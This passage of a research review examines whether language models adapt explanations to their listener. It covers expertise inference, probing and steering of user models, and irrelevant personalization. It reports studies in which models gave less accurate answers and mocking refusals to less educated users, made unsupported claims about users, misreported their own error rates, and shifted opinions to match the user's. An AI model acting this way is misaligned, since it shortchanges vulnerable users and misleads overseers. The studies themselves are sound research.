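The experts didn't agree very closely, but on average they found the most tailored explanations less helpful than the ones from a simple prompt. An explanation of DNA for game developers shows how this can happen. With the simple prompt, the model gave a standard account of the double helix, the four bases and how cells make proteins, then ended with a sentence about using DNA as an analogy for character customization and other game features. That sentence is little more than an acknowledgment of the audience, but the rest answers the question.

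The steered version compared DNA to the blueprint of a game and genes to functions in its code. It then advised the reader to add comments to complicated code, and never mentioned bases or proteins. The reader's profession did change the content, but the explanation now contains very little about DNA. A game developer who asks how DNA works is an expert in games and probably a beginner in biology. The model can use their profession to choose a good comparison, but not to decide which biological facts to leave out.

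The classifier could not detect this problem because it gives higher scores to text that resembles what game developers write, including an answer that drifts from DNA to programming. The results for the eleven groups are therefore good evidence that a detailed description of the audience changes an answer, but not that the change helps the reader.

Computer code may be a better subject for this kind of adaptation. In *Can LLM Code Explanations Adapt to Diverse Problem-Solvers' Needs?*, Anderson, Piorkowski and colleagues (2026) described people's problem-solving styles in the prompt instead of their age or expertise. They identified 13 kinds of linguistic adaptation in 1,072 explanations by six open-weight models, and some models adapted more often than others. Encouragingly, this shows that models can respond to finer distinctions than "beginner" and "expert". But a linguistic adaptation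 need not change the facts or steps in an explanation, and identifying these adaptations doesn't show whether programmers with a given style found the explanations easier to use.

### Accuracy in answers for experts

In *Are Today's LLMs Ready to Explain Well-Being Concepts?*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) report the most favorable results for large models. They asked ten models to explain 2,194 concepts in mental, physical and social well-being, once for the general public and once for experts. Two LLM judges scored the answers from 1 to 5. They scored answers for the public on simple language, brevity, relatable examples and practical advice, and answers for experts on professional terminology, depth, criticism of the concept and references to research. They scored both on accuracy.

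On a sample of 300 concepts, the four large models averaged 4.17 to 4.25 for the public and 4.00 to 4.10 for experts. Smaller models did much worse, especially for experts. The best, Qwen-3-14B, averaged 3.26 for the public and 2.78 for experts. The large models' scores suggest that they can meet different requirements when the prompt names the audience. This evidence would be stronger if the judges had also scored each answer by the other audience's criteria, because a long answer that combined simple examples with references might do fairly well on both.

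Accuracy fell sharply in the versions for experts, from 4.72 to 3.41 for DeepSeek-V3 and from 4.73 to 3.72 for o4-mini. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models are more likely to make things up when they write for experts. This is plausible because an expert answer usually makes more specific claims, and each one is another chance to be wrong. If every claim had a 2% chance of being false, an answer with five independent claims would contain an error about 10% of the time, and one with 20 claims about 33%.

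The measured fall in accuracy may be exaggerated because the judges compared each answer with definitions from Wikipedia and dictionaries. An expert answer that correctly explains why researchers reject the usual definition could lose points, even though the same judges were supposed to reward criticism of the concept. The judges also agreed less with human raters about the expert answers than about those for the public. Researchers would have to check each claim in the expert answers against specialist sources to find out how many real errors they contain.

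Fichtel and colleagues checked individual facts against Wikipedia. On the science questions, Wikipedia supported 32% of the facts in one model's explanations when the prompt named only the group, 30% when the prompt also listed the group's attributes, and 23% with steering added. Some of the unsupported statements may be true, since a Wikipedia article about DNA is unlikely to mention game code. But the human experts also found the steered explanations less plausible, so checking against Wikipedia probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

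Simplifying an answer can also make it less accurate. In *Who Are You Explaining To?*, the elaborate system's patient texts scored 0.698 on how faithfully they reported whether each factor raised or lowered the predicted risk, compared with 0.992 for Qwen3.6 with a single prompt that named the patient. Patients need to know which way their body mass index affects the prediction, even if they don't need its exact value.

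Errors in expert answers may be less harmful when the reader really is an expert. A pharmacist will probably notice a false statement about penicillin, but a student who asks for the expert version to get more detail may not. The student is also more likely to get a false statement than someone who asked for the simple version.

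## What the model infers about the listener, and whether it uses it

Most users never say who they are. Someone who asks "Does clarithromycin raise simvastatin levels enough to matter over a five-day course?" is probably a pharmacist or a doctor, but the model has to infer that from the question. To tailor the answer well, the prompt has to contain a usable cue, the model has to draw the right conclusion from it, and that conclusion has to improve the answer. Any of these steps can fail. The model may mistake a pharmacist for a patient, recognize the pharmacist but give the same answer it gives everyone, or change the answer and make it worse.

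### Judging expertise from a question

A single question is often poor evidence of expertise. Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, gave GPT-4o exam-style questions and had it rate the asker's expertise on a five-level scale from novice to expert, or answer "unknown". They ran each question five times. Agreement between the runs was 41 for one set of questions and 31 for another, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement. The model chose "unknown" for 83% of the second set, which is arguably the right response to a question anybody might ask.

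Cao and Huang then measured accuracy, using simulated users and human participants who each played someone at an assigned level of expertise. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified the level from the question alone 16–22% of the time, while guessing among the five levels would be right 20% of the time. A question reveals little about its author's level when the experimenters have assigned it. The result shows that these questions didn't reveal expertise, so it isn't evidence that models overlook expertise when a question does reveal it.

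Asking the user worked much better. Cao and Huang's system asked each user an average of 1.2 questions before answering, and its accuracy rose to 77–87% with the simulated users and 56–77% with the human participants. The participants had a list of the concepts they were supposed to know, so the system might be less accurate with real users. Even so, one well-chosen question seems to reveal more about a user than close reading of the original request.

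Knowing the user's level did not clearly improve the answers. For GPT-4o with simulated users, accuracy on one set of questions rose from 16% to 77%, but the score for how well the answers suited the user's level rose only from 3.69 to 3.83. In the evaluation with people, the system scored 4.62, and an older method that relied on earlier conversations scored 3.41. People may have noticed improvements that the automated evaluation missed, or they may have liked being asked questions.

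Real users' questions contain more clues. Park, Tark and Gong (2026), in *ExPerT*, collected 1,270 questions from 40 people, mainly university students, who used a chatbot to research tasks in chemistry, computer science and business. The participants rated their own expertise for every question, again on five levels. The table shows how far different methods were from these ratings on average:

| Basis for the judgment | Average error, in levels |
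|---|---|
| Profiles or earlier conversation (four existing methods) | 1.16–1.35 |
| None: always answering "novice" | 0.95 |
| Typing patterns, plus ten of the user's rated questions | 0.79 |
| Text of the question, plus ten of the user's rated questions | 0.49 |
| Text and typing patterns, plus ten of the user's rated questions | 0.40 |

Participants called themselves novices for 651 of the 1,270 questions, so always answering "novice" would be correct about 51% of the time. All four existing methods did worse. One placed most people in the middle of the scale, which caused many errors because about half of the ratings were at the bottom.

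The new method did much better, but it had information that a chatbot usually lacks. For each judgment, GPT-4.1 saw ten other questions from the same user and that user's own ratings. In one case, it started from the earlier ratings when explaining why it chose "beginner". Its errors were larger when the examples came from other people. The experiment therefore shows that a model can apply what users have said about themselves to a new question, but it is weaker evidence that a model can judge a stranger.

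Typing patterns helped because experts typed technical terms faster and more evenly. One expert wrote, "Tell me everything that you know about priority scheduling and multilevel queue scheduling." From the text alone, the model took this for a novice's request for an overview. With the typing data added, it correctly chose "expert". Many participants' ratings also varied within a subject, rising as they learned and falling when they met something unfamiliar, which a profile such as "computer scientist" can't capture.

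### The same fact in different forms

How a model learns a fact about the user also matters. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of conveying a user's age, gender or ethnicity to seven models. Four used a name or a direct statement, placed in either the user's message or the system prompt (the operator's instructions). The other two supplied an earlier conversation, written either by a real person from the relevant demographic group or by a language model imitating one. The models then answered questions about topics such as symptoms, salaries and benefits.

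Eight tasks and three attributes gave 24 combinations in which answers might differ between groups. Names in the system prompt produced significant differences in one of them, real people's conversations in nine, and direct statements in the user's message in 20. In seven of the nine, no other cue produced exactly the same pattern as the real conversations, so direct statements didn't simply make the same differences stronger.

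Most of these tasks had yes-or-no answers that shouldn't depend on the user's group, so a model that ignored the cue was usually behaving well. The question also affected the answers far more than the cue did, since the models' average answers correlated at 0.91–0.96 across forms of cue. But the results suggest a problem for listener-swap tests that rely on a sentence such as "I am a pharmacist". A user who says this probably wants the model to take it into account, and the model may respond to that implied request. It may adapt much less to someone who merely writes like a pharmacist.

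### Claims that the cues don't support

Models also draw conclusions from almost nothing. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about an invented user, for example that the user was a software engineer, had gone rock climbing and owned a cat. The models then did six tasks, such as choosing a birthday present, writing a dating profile and describing the user's apartment. Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the 12, sorted the resulting 143,616 claims about users into four categories:

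- Grounded claims repeat what the user said.
- Reasonable claims go one common-sense step further.
- Stereotyped claims rely on what people of that job or group are supposedly like.
- Fabricated claims have no basis at all.

Stereotyped and fabricated claims together made up between 35% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 49% (Qwen3-8B) of each model's claims. A person who checked 400 of the claims agreed with Claude 95% of the time about whether a claim was supported. Fabricated claims were about three times as common as stereotyped ones, though the share of unsupported claims was higher for users who fitted a stereotype (45%) than for users who defied one (37%).

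The tasks explain part of this. A model asked to describe an apartment from three facts about its owner has to invent details, and 58% of the claims in that task were unsupported. A letter of recommendation also encourages invention, because it is useless without achievements. Choosing a present is more like giving an explanation, because a model can do it using only what the user has said. Even in that task, 27% of the claims were unsupported.

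Sun and colleagues also had each model sort its own claims into the same categories. Qwen3-8B labeled 13% of its claims unsupported, while Claude, the judge, labeled 49% of them unsupported. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 58% and 43%. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between the self-reported and judged rates was −0.60, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, so the models that reported the fewest unsupported claims tended to make the most. With so few models, this estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so the two rankings may be unrelated.

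The most likely explanation is that some models apply the word "reasonable" much more generously than others. That makes self-reports a bad way to choose between models, but they can still help compare answers from the same model. If each model's answers are split into a better and a worse half by the judge's ratings, and one answer is drawn from each half, the self-reports would identify the worse answer more than 75% of the time for nine of the 12 models.

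A wrong guess can outlast the conversation if a chatbot stores notes about its users. In a small trial with two invented users, GPT-5.5's notes grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes to 125 over eight rounds of conversation. They still included an "urban professional lifestyle" after one user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The models were instructed to keep earlier attributes, which inflated the counts, but Sun and colleagues found no case of a model withdrawing an inference because the user contradicted it.

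### Reading the inference from inside the model

If a model's description of its own inferences is unreliable, researchers can look for the inferences in its internal activity. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a property, such as the user's education, from these numbers. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes on Llama 2 Chat, a model with 13 billion parameters, roughly as follows:

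1. Language models play users with a known age, gender, education or social class, and generate thousands of conversations.
2. The researchers add a line such as "I think the education of this user is" to each conversation and record the 5,120 activations at the last word.
3. The probe learns a weight for each activation. It multiplies the activations *x* by their weights *θ*, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability:

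> p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀))

4. The researchers test the probe on the fifth of the conversations that they left out of the training.

At the best layer, the probes were right 98% of the time for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for social class. Chen and colleagues took this as evidence that the model contains a "user model", an internal picture of the person it is talking to.

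In *How High Is 0.6?* (October 2026), Garg repeated the exercise without looking inside the model. A classifier that saw only short sequences of text from the conversations was right 92–98% of the time, and it did as well with only the user's side. The accuracy of every original probe fell within the classifier's margin of error.

This matters because a model computes its activations from the text, so they carry traces of the words. If a user mentions "my grandchildren", a probe could pick up the phrase whether or not the model has concluded that the user is old. Garg therefore treats the text classifier's accuracy as a floor and asks how much of the remaining distance to perfect accuracy, the ceiling, a probe covers:

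> share covered = (probe − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

With a floor of 95% and a probe at 96%, the probe covers (0.96 − 0.95) ÷ (1 − 0.95), or 0.2, of the distance from the floor to a perfect score, and chance variation in the sample could account for all of it. Other probes do far better by this standard. In one study, researchers trained a probe to detect true statements about which of two numbers is larger, then tested it on statements about Spanish translations. A text classifier trained the same way scored 49%, no better than guessing. The probe scored 97%, covering 94% of the distance.

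Garg's reanalysis doesn't rule out that Llama 2 forms a model of its users. A person who infers age from a phrase like "my grandchildren" has still formed a belief about the speaker. The role-played conversations were written to reveal the attribute, so a probe would score about 96% whether or not Llama 2 had a user model. A better test would use conversations whose wording differs from the training examples. When Garg trained the text classifier on conversations from GPT-3.5 and tested it on those from Llama 2, its accuracy fell to 76–90%. A probe that stayed near 96% under the same conditions would be much stronger evidence of a user model.

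A newer method, described in a paper in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, trains one copy of a model to put its activations into words and another copy to reconstruct the activations from that description. In Claude models up to Opus 4.6, the descriptions mentioned traits of the user such as gender, which extends the evidence to far more capable models than Llama 2. But the descriptions might only restate what the user's words reveal, so they need the same comparison with the text.

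### Changing the inference

Probes can't show whether a model uses the information they find. To test that, researchers can steer the model and see whether the answer changes while the prompt stays the same:

> new activations = old activations + N × v

Here *v* is a direction associated with an attribute, such as a low level of education, and *N* sets how strongly it is applied. Chen and colleagues took the directions from their probes and applied them at ten layers for every word of the answer. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and generated two answers to each question, one for each extreme of the attribute. They then asked GPT-4 to match each answer to the kind of user. With the most effective probes, it was right 93–100% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

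GPT-4 may have told the answers apart by their vocabulary or tone, but at least one change affected the content. Asked about getting to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered it toward a user of low social class, it said there were no direct flights. Listing cheap flights first might have helped a traveler on a budget, but this answer falsely denied that an option existed.

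Steering can also create an effect that doesn't occur naturally. Pushing the activations toward "low social class" may work like slipping the word "cheap" into the prompt, which would change the answer even if the model normally ignored the user's class. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, tried to get closer to what a model itself infers. By a "belief" they mean the answer a model gives to a multiple-choice question about the user. Their method has four steps:

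1. Show the model a conversation, mostly real ones or prompts written to get around safety rules, and record the probability it gives to each option, such as "school" or "university" for the user's education.
2. Compress the model's activations from that conversation into 128 numbers, a thirty-second of the original amount.
3. Give the same question to a second copy of the model that hasn't seen the conversation, and add an expanded version of the 128 numbers to its activations.
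4. Adjust the compression and the expansion until the second copy gives nearly the same probabilities as the first.

The second copy gets information about the user only through the 128 numbers, so these must contain whatever the first copy used to answer. To change an inference, the researchers take the average numbers for users the model infers went to university, subtract the average for users it infers did not, and add the difference to the 128 numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B this changed 78% of the answers about the user, compared with 21% for ordinary steering and 13% for a random push of the same size. In the two other small models that Holmov and colleagues tested, the method beat ordinary steering by 13 and 23 percentage points.

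In Llama, changing one belief about the user also changed 37% of the answers about other attributes. Pushing the model toward "less educated" might therefore also make the user seem poorer, so a researcher couldn't attribute the new answer to education alone.

These changes affected what the model wrote. When the researchers lowered the user's apparent income, the model gave cheaper recommendations in response to the same travel question. When they made the user seem well-meaning instead of hostile, it refused the same harmful requests considerably less often. Changing the inferred gender had little more effect on refusals than a random change. Since a refusal removes the whole answer, this is good evidence that an inference about the listener can affect content. The evidence about ordinary explanations is weaker because it consists of a few examples. None of the 13 attributes in the study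 was knowledge of a subject, though education and the complexity of the user's reasoning come close.

Holmov and colleagues also found that models seem to represent stated and inferred attributes differently. Probes trained on prompts that began with an explicit cue about the user scored 0.98–0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts, but only 0.39–0.43 on attributes the models had inferred from natural conversations. This may help explain why Weeber and colleagues got such different results from statements and conversation histories. "I am a pharmacist" and a page of pharmacist-like questions may produce different internal states in the model, even if a human reader would draw the same conclusion from both.

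### Knowing something without using it

A model can correctly infer something about the listener and still not act on it. In the tutoring experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized what learners already knew but barely used that information to decide how much support to give them.

When Sun and colleagues had the 12 models list everything they could infer from the three facts, with evidence for each inference, only 0.7–4.6% of the inferences were incorrect. In the six tasks, though, about 42% of the claims were unsupported. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models can recognize that certain inferences are unwarranted but make them anyway. The comparison isn't quite fair, because caution helps when listing inferences with evidence but hurts when writing a dating profile. Giving the models the same task with and without an instruction to use only supported facts would separate the two explanations.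 Even so, a user who checks what a chatbot has inferred and finds the list accurate can't assume that its next answer will stick to the list.

Putting the inference into the prompt as an instruction seems to help. In a follow-up by Park and colleagues, 16 participants returned to rate three new answers to questions they had asked before, written by a version of GPT-5.3. The average ratings out of 5 were:

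| Information about the user's expertise | All questions | "Intermediate" questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.66 |
| Level inferred by the system | 3.98 | 3.83 |
| Level reported by the user | 4.01 | 3.67 |

The inferred level worked about as well as the real one, so small errors of inference apparently did little harm. The prompt included both the level and a description of the detail, terminology and complexity that would suit it. This fits the earlier finding that a model may do better when a prompt describes what to change as well as who is reading. Users who called themselves intermediate gained almost nothing from having their reported level in the prompt, perhaps because the model's ordinary answers already suited them. However, these ratings measure satisfaction, and satisfied users haven't necessarily understood more.

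Models can also use an inference about the user without mentioning it. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues presented Claude with 280 user identities through Claude Code, a coding tool that can include the user's email address in the prompt. Some were well-known AI researchers, some were celebrities, and the rest were people with ordinary names. The tasks had nothing to do with the user's identity, and included grading an answer, estimating the chance of solving a hard problem, and responding to requests that might or might not be harmful.

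On average, Claude was about 1.5 percentage points less confident with the famous AI researchers than with the general population, and it graded them more harshly by 0.11 points out of 10. Some individual differences were larger. On the borderline requests, Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, got substantive help 8 percentage points more often than the general population, and the linguist Emily Bender got it 13 points less often. The most extreme results among 280 people will partly reflect luck. But Zhong and colleagues also tested Askell's identity on 24 models from several companies, and 22 reported lower confidence in their own behavior than they did with ordinary users, 16 significantly so.

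Claude's reasoning mentioned the user's identity in 118 of 14,066 trials, but the researchers could see only summaries of that reasoning. Giving help to one person and withholding it from another is a difference in content, so a model may be responding to who its listener is even when it doesn't mention them. However, nothing suggests that these differences matched what the users knew or needed.

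### Worse answers for some users

A model can also infer that a user has little education and then give less accurate information. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short biography of the user in front of multiple-choice questions and told GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B to choose one of the answers. In one experiment, pairs of biographies had the same hobbies and similar language but differed in education. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 science questions that each model answered correctly:

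| User's biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| American, more educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| American, less educated | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

Claude's results are the most troubling. Compared with no biography, its accuracy was 0.8 points lower for the educated Iranian, 3.9 points lower for the less educated American, and 26.3 points lower for the less educated Iranian, a far larger drop than the two separate effects would suggest. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed here, though with other biographies it dropped by 2 to 3 points for less educated users from the United States, Iran and China. Llama did badly with every biography and worse for the educated American than for the less educated one, so the extra text may have confused it regardless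 of the user's education.

Some of Claude's lost accuracy came from refusals, which counted as failures to answer correctly. Across the experiments, Claude refused to choose an answer almost 11% of the time for less educated, non-native English speakers, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It refused to answer less educated users from Iran or Russia on topics including anatomy, women's health and nuclear power. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found condescending or mocking language in 44% of the refusals they examined for less educated users, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users. Some of the refusals to less educated users imitated broken English.

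The correct answer to these questions is the same for everyone, and the model only had to select it, so the errors can't be a side effect of simplifying an explanation. They are a real change in content that leaves the listener worse off. A listener-swap test that only counted changed facts would score this as adaptation. Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, set the sensible standard that models should answer such questions truthfully whatever users have disclosed about themselves.

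The biographies stated or strongly implied the user's education, so the experiment doesn't show that Claude would have inferred it from ordinary chat. However, chatbots that remember personal details may add similar information before a question. The three models also date from 2024, and today's strongest models may treat these users better. Weeber and colleagues found unequal accuracy again in later tests, which included smaller models from several companies. When the models judged whether medical claims were true, their accuracy could be more than 5 percentage points lower for non-binary users than for men. The truth of a medical claim doesn't depend on the reader's gender, so that difference can't be useful tailoring.

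## Acknowledgment without adaptation, and why automated judges reward it

A chatbot with a stored note that its user is a software engineer can mention the user's job in every answer and still explain everything as it would to anyone else. The signaling hypothesis predicts that models often do this. Experiments from 2026 found models doing it, and some LLM judges scored such answers higher than people did. The same experiments also found evidence that details about the user change the content of answers, though not always to the user's benefit.

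### Personalized answers next to generic ones

In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had a model list attributes of users, such as being a Java developer, from real chatbot conversations. They then asked three people which attributes should influence the answer to a new question. Five models each answered the question twice, once with the attributes that at least two of the three people considered relevant and once with no information about the user. The same people saw both answers in random order and, for each attribute, rated their preference from 1 (strongly favoring the generic answer) to 5 (strongly favoring the personalized one), with 3 as neutral.

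In 54.6% of cases the rating was 3 (a tie) or lower, so the personalized answer was no better than the generic one. The average rating was 3.18, slightly in favor of personalization. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored just above neutral, while personalization made Qwen3.5's and Gemma 4's answers slightly worse.

These conditions were favorable because people had already removed the irrelevant attributes. When the models did the selecting, they marked 40–60% of attributes as relevant, while people marked about 20%. One small model, Qwen3-4B, marked a user's creativity as relevant to a question about the difference between a mode and a scale in music, on the grounds that a creative person might appreciate more examples. Language Interaction Lab's *Who Is Personalization Actually For?*, a summary by the same researchers, mentions a computer-themed vacation for someone who once said they were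 a software engineer.

Zhang and colleagues describe a common failure in which an answer opens with a phrase like "Given your interest in machine learning" but doesn't meaningfully adapt the content. We can't tell from the ratings how often this happened, because an answer might tie with the generic one if it contains the same facts, or if it contains different facts that are no more useful. Counting the facts that the two answers shared would have separated these cases, but nobody did this.

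The raters were also judging on behalf of people they didn't know. A Java developer might value a detail that someone else would overlook, or be more irritated by the phrase "as a Java developer". The raters' scores correlated with one another at only about 0.33, so they often disagreed about what a given user would want.

### What LLM judges reward

The five models also acted as judges of the same pairs of answers. All of them rated personalization more highly than people did:

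| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.18 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |

Llama gave by far the highest ratings, but they also correlated best with people's. A judge can greatly overrate personalization in general and still be fairly good at telling which personalized answers are better. Human raters agree only modestly with each other. If two of them typically correlate at 0.33, one should correlate with the average of the other two at only about 0.40. By that standard, Llama and Claude ranked the answers nearly as well as one more person would have, but Qwen and Gemma did not.

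To test whether the judges rewarded acknowledgment, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 identify the answers that explicitly mentioned an attribute of the user. They then subtracted each judge's average rating of answers without a mention from its average rating of answers with one. For people the gap was 0.03, so mentions made almost no difference. Several of the open-weight judges rated answers with mentions higher. GPT-5.4 rated them 0.07 lower, and Claude rated them 0.39 lower.

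This comparison doesn't separate the effect of mentions from differences between models. Some models mention attributes far more often than others, and those models may also write better or worse answers for other reasons. People might like mentions but dislike the models that use them most, and the two effects could cancel out. A better test would be to add "Given your interest in machine learning" to a copy of an answer and have people and automated judges rate both versions.

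Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned attributes in 5% of its answers, the lowest rate of the five models. The models that mentioned attributes more often when writing also tended to reward mentions more when judging, with a rank correlation of 0.90. If this pattern is real, developers who use a model to grade its own answers, or those of a closely related model, might never notice that the answers acknowledge attributes too often.

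But five models are a very small sample. They can be ranked in 120 different orders, and a correlation of 0.90 means that the two rankings differ only by a swap of two adjacent models. By chance, 5 of the 120 orders, or about 4%, would match at least that well, and another 5 would be at least as strongly correlated in the opposite direction. Claude also appears to rank last in both. Without it, the correlation among the other four would be 0.80, and 4 of the 24 possible orders, or 17%, would match at least that well by chance. The pattern is plausible but needs testing on more models.

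Judges can also differ on whether adaptation has to be visible. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) used two judges to score how well a system adapted to users' personalities. Gemma 4 gave the minimum score whenever the adaptation wasn't explicit, and averaged 1.38 out of 5 for a system that didn't try to adapt. GPT-5-mini gave the same system 3.06, because it rated a calm, organized manner as suitable for many users anyway. The judges' raw scores correlated at only 0.15, but the judges agreed closely (0.92) on which personality traits gained most when the system knew the user's personality. The improvement over a generic system is therefore safer to report than a score alone.

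### Irrelevant details in factual answers

Mentioning the user is easiest to recognize as mere signaling when the question has the same answer for everyone. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models such questions with and without a user profile. Their framework, PRISK, uses profiles with ten fields, including profession, health and emotional state.

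In one example, a user whose profile described a widowed former police officer asked what GDP measures and how it differs from GNP. Claude Haiku 4.5 defined both correctly, then added, "Given your background as a retired police officer", and compared GDP to the crime statistics that measure a city's safety. Wang and colleagues call this "superficial attribute injection", which they define as adding an irrelevant attribute as decoration before or after an answer whose substance is largely unaffected. The comparison is a borderline case because an analogy can help someone understand, but this one explains little about GDP.

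In two other answers, irrelevant details about the listener led the models to add content that did not explain the concept any better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned a definition of the time value of money into savings advice for an intern on a tight budget. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained a balance sheet and then suggested that the user, a sleep-deprived new parent, contact a college counseling service.

Wang and colleagues did not count superficial attribute injection separately. They had GPT-5.1 score every kind of irrelevant personalization together, from 1 for explicitly naming attributes that have no bearing on the question to 5 for treating the question on its merits. They then converted the scores to percentages:

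> percentage = (score − 1) ÷ 4 × 100

A result of 100% means no irrelevant personalization. Six annotators each checked 34 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 82–97% of them. Because they reviewed the judge's score and reasons instead of scoring the answers themselves, they probably agreed more often than they otherwise would have.

The 13 models scored 99–100% without a profile and 11–97% with one. The next table shows six of these models, along with results from a separate test of open-ended questions, such as how to earn extra income. For that test, the researchers pooled the suggestions from answers to 50 profiles, had a language model decide which would be useful to each user, and measured what share of the useful suggestions an answer included.

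| Model | Free of irrelevant details, with profile | Useful suggestions included, without profile | Useful suggestions included, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 97.3% | 86.5% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 87.4% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.0% | 77.8% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.5% | 80.0% | 40.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.5% | 86.2% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.7% | 71.3% | 37.0% |

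Claude Sonnet 4.6 does badly on PRISK, although it rarely mentioned attributes in the study by Zhang and colleagues. The two results are compatible because the prompts differed. Zhang and colleagues gave the model only attributes that people had judged relevant, whereas the PRISK prompts contained a long profile, an instruction to personalize, and questions to which nothing in the profile was relevant. How often a model acknowledges attributes apparently depends a great deal on what the prompt contains and how that content is presented.

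The last two columns show that every model in the table left out many more useful suggestions when it had a profile. This is evidence against the signaling hypothesis, because a model that only signaled would make the same suggestions with or without a profile. GPT-5.4 added few irrelevant details to its factual answers but lost more useful suggestions than Claude did, so visible acknowledgment is a poor guide to how much a profile has changed the content.

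These omissions often followed stereotypes, whereas good tailoring would shorten the list by leaving out what doesn't suit the user. On the question about extra income, the models steered users aged 22 or under toward online surveys and small digital tasks, and suggested consulting less often to people in poor health. One weakness of the measure is that a language model decided what was useful to whom. Individual annotators agreed with between 71% and 97% of its decisions.

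Wang and colleagues also asked models to consider whether the user's information was necessary before answering. When the prompt included a profile and excerpts from earlier conversations, this instruction raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant details from 15.6% to 91.0%. But the share of useful suggestions rose only from 30.6% to 38.9%, far below the 83.0% the model achieved with no user information. The instruction easily removed the visible signs that the model was using the user's information, but not most of that information's effect on the suggestions.

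Annotators did not seem to mind the irrelevant details much. They rated answers to the factual questions 3.1 out of 5 for usefulness without a profile and 3.4 with one. They may have enjoyed the personal touch, or found some of the extra advice useful even though it didn't answer the question.

### Warmer and less direct answers

A profile can also change an answer's manner without the model ever mentioning it. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models 250 requests for personal advice and 250 accounts of conflicts. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and in each of these cases the forum had decided that they were. The models answered every question with and without a randomly chosen profile that described the user's age, education,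 personality and so on. GPT-4o-mini then compared the two answers. This table shows how often it chose the personalized one, where 50% means the profile made no difference:

| Which answer has more of this? | Advice | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 65.8% | 63.8% |
| Indirect language | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| Acceptance of how the user frames the problem | 26.8% | 50.9% |
| Blame for the user | – | 50.3% |

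Validation meant phrases such as "that must be tough", and indirect language meant "you might consider" instead of "you should". Such hedges count as politeness markers because they don't express doubt about a fact. In the conflicts, the profile made the answers gentler without changing how much responsibility they assigned to the user, which is close to what the signaling hypothesis predicts.

The advice answers also changed in substance. With a profile, models were much more likely to question how the user had framed the problem. If someone asks how to avoid regretting large purchases, the generic answer might give shopping tips, while the personalized answer might suggest that anxiety is the real cause. That would be a change of content, although the traits were random and the diagnosis might be wrong. GPT-4o-mini may instead have counted any discussion of the user's personality as a new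 perspective on the problem.

In a third setting, a debate, Kelley and Riedl checked whether the effect came from the profile or just from a longer prompt. When the user disagreed with Qwen3 235B, GPT-4o-mini judged the answer generated with a full profile more open to the user's position 84.5% of the time. Two sentences of demographic information had almost the same effect (83.5%), but a passage about Washington, DC, had none (50.0%).

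They also tested factual multiple-choice questions in philosophy and law, with the user claiming to believe strongly in a wrong answer. This claim lowered the models' average accuracy by about the same amount with or without a user profile. In philosophy, accuracy fell by 14 percentage points without a profile and 15 with one. In law, it fell by 15 and 16 points. For most models, the profile made no significant difference to how often they agreed with the wrong answer, and Mistral Small agreed less often on the law questions when it had a profile (57.2%, down from 67.8%).

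These results show that a profile can make a model more polite without making it more willing to endorse a false answer. They don't show whether a profile changes the informational depth of the answers. In the factual test the model answered with a single letter, so depth couldn't be measured. In the other tests Kelley and Riedl asked for about 250 words, so sympathy takes up space that an explanation could have used. For example, 30 words of validation would leave 220 for everything else, a reduction of 12%. Counting the atomic facts in the existing answers could show whether the model fits the same facts into the remaining space or drops some of them.

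The profiles also contained no opinions. Wang and colleagues included opinions in theirs, such as a dislike of German Idealism, and then asked the model to assess a philosopher. When a question had already produced a biased assessment, reversing the user's stated preference reversed the direction of the answer 94.8% of the time. So a model may give the same answer to a multiple-choice law question regardless of the user's profile and still change its assessment of Hegel to match the user's opinion.

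### Pretending to know the user

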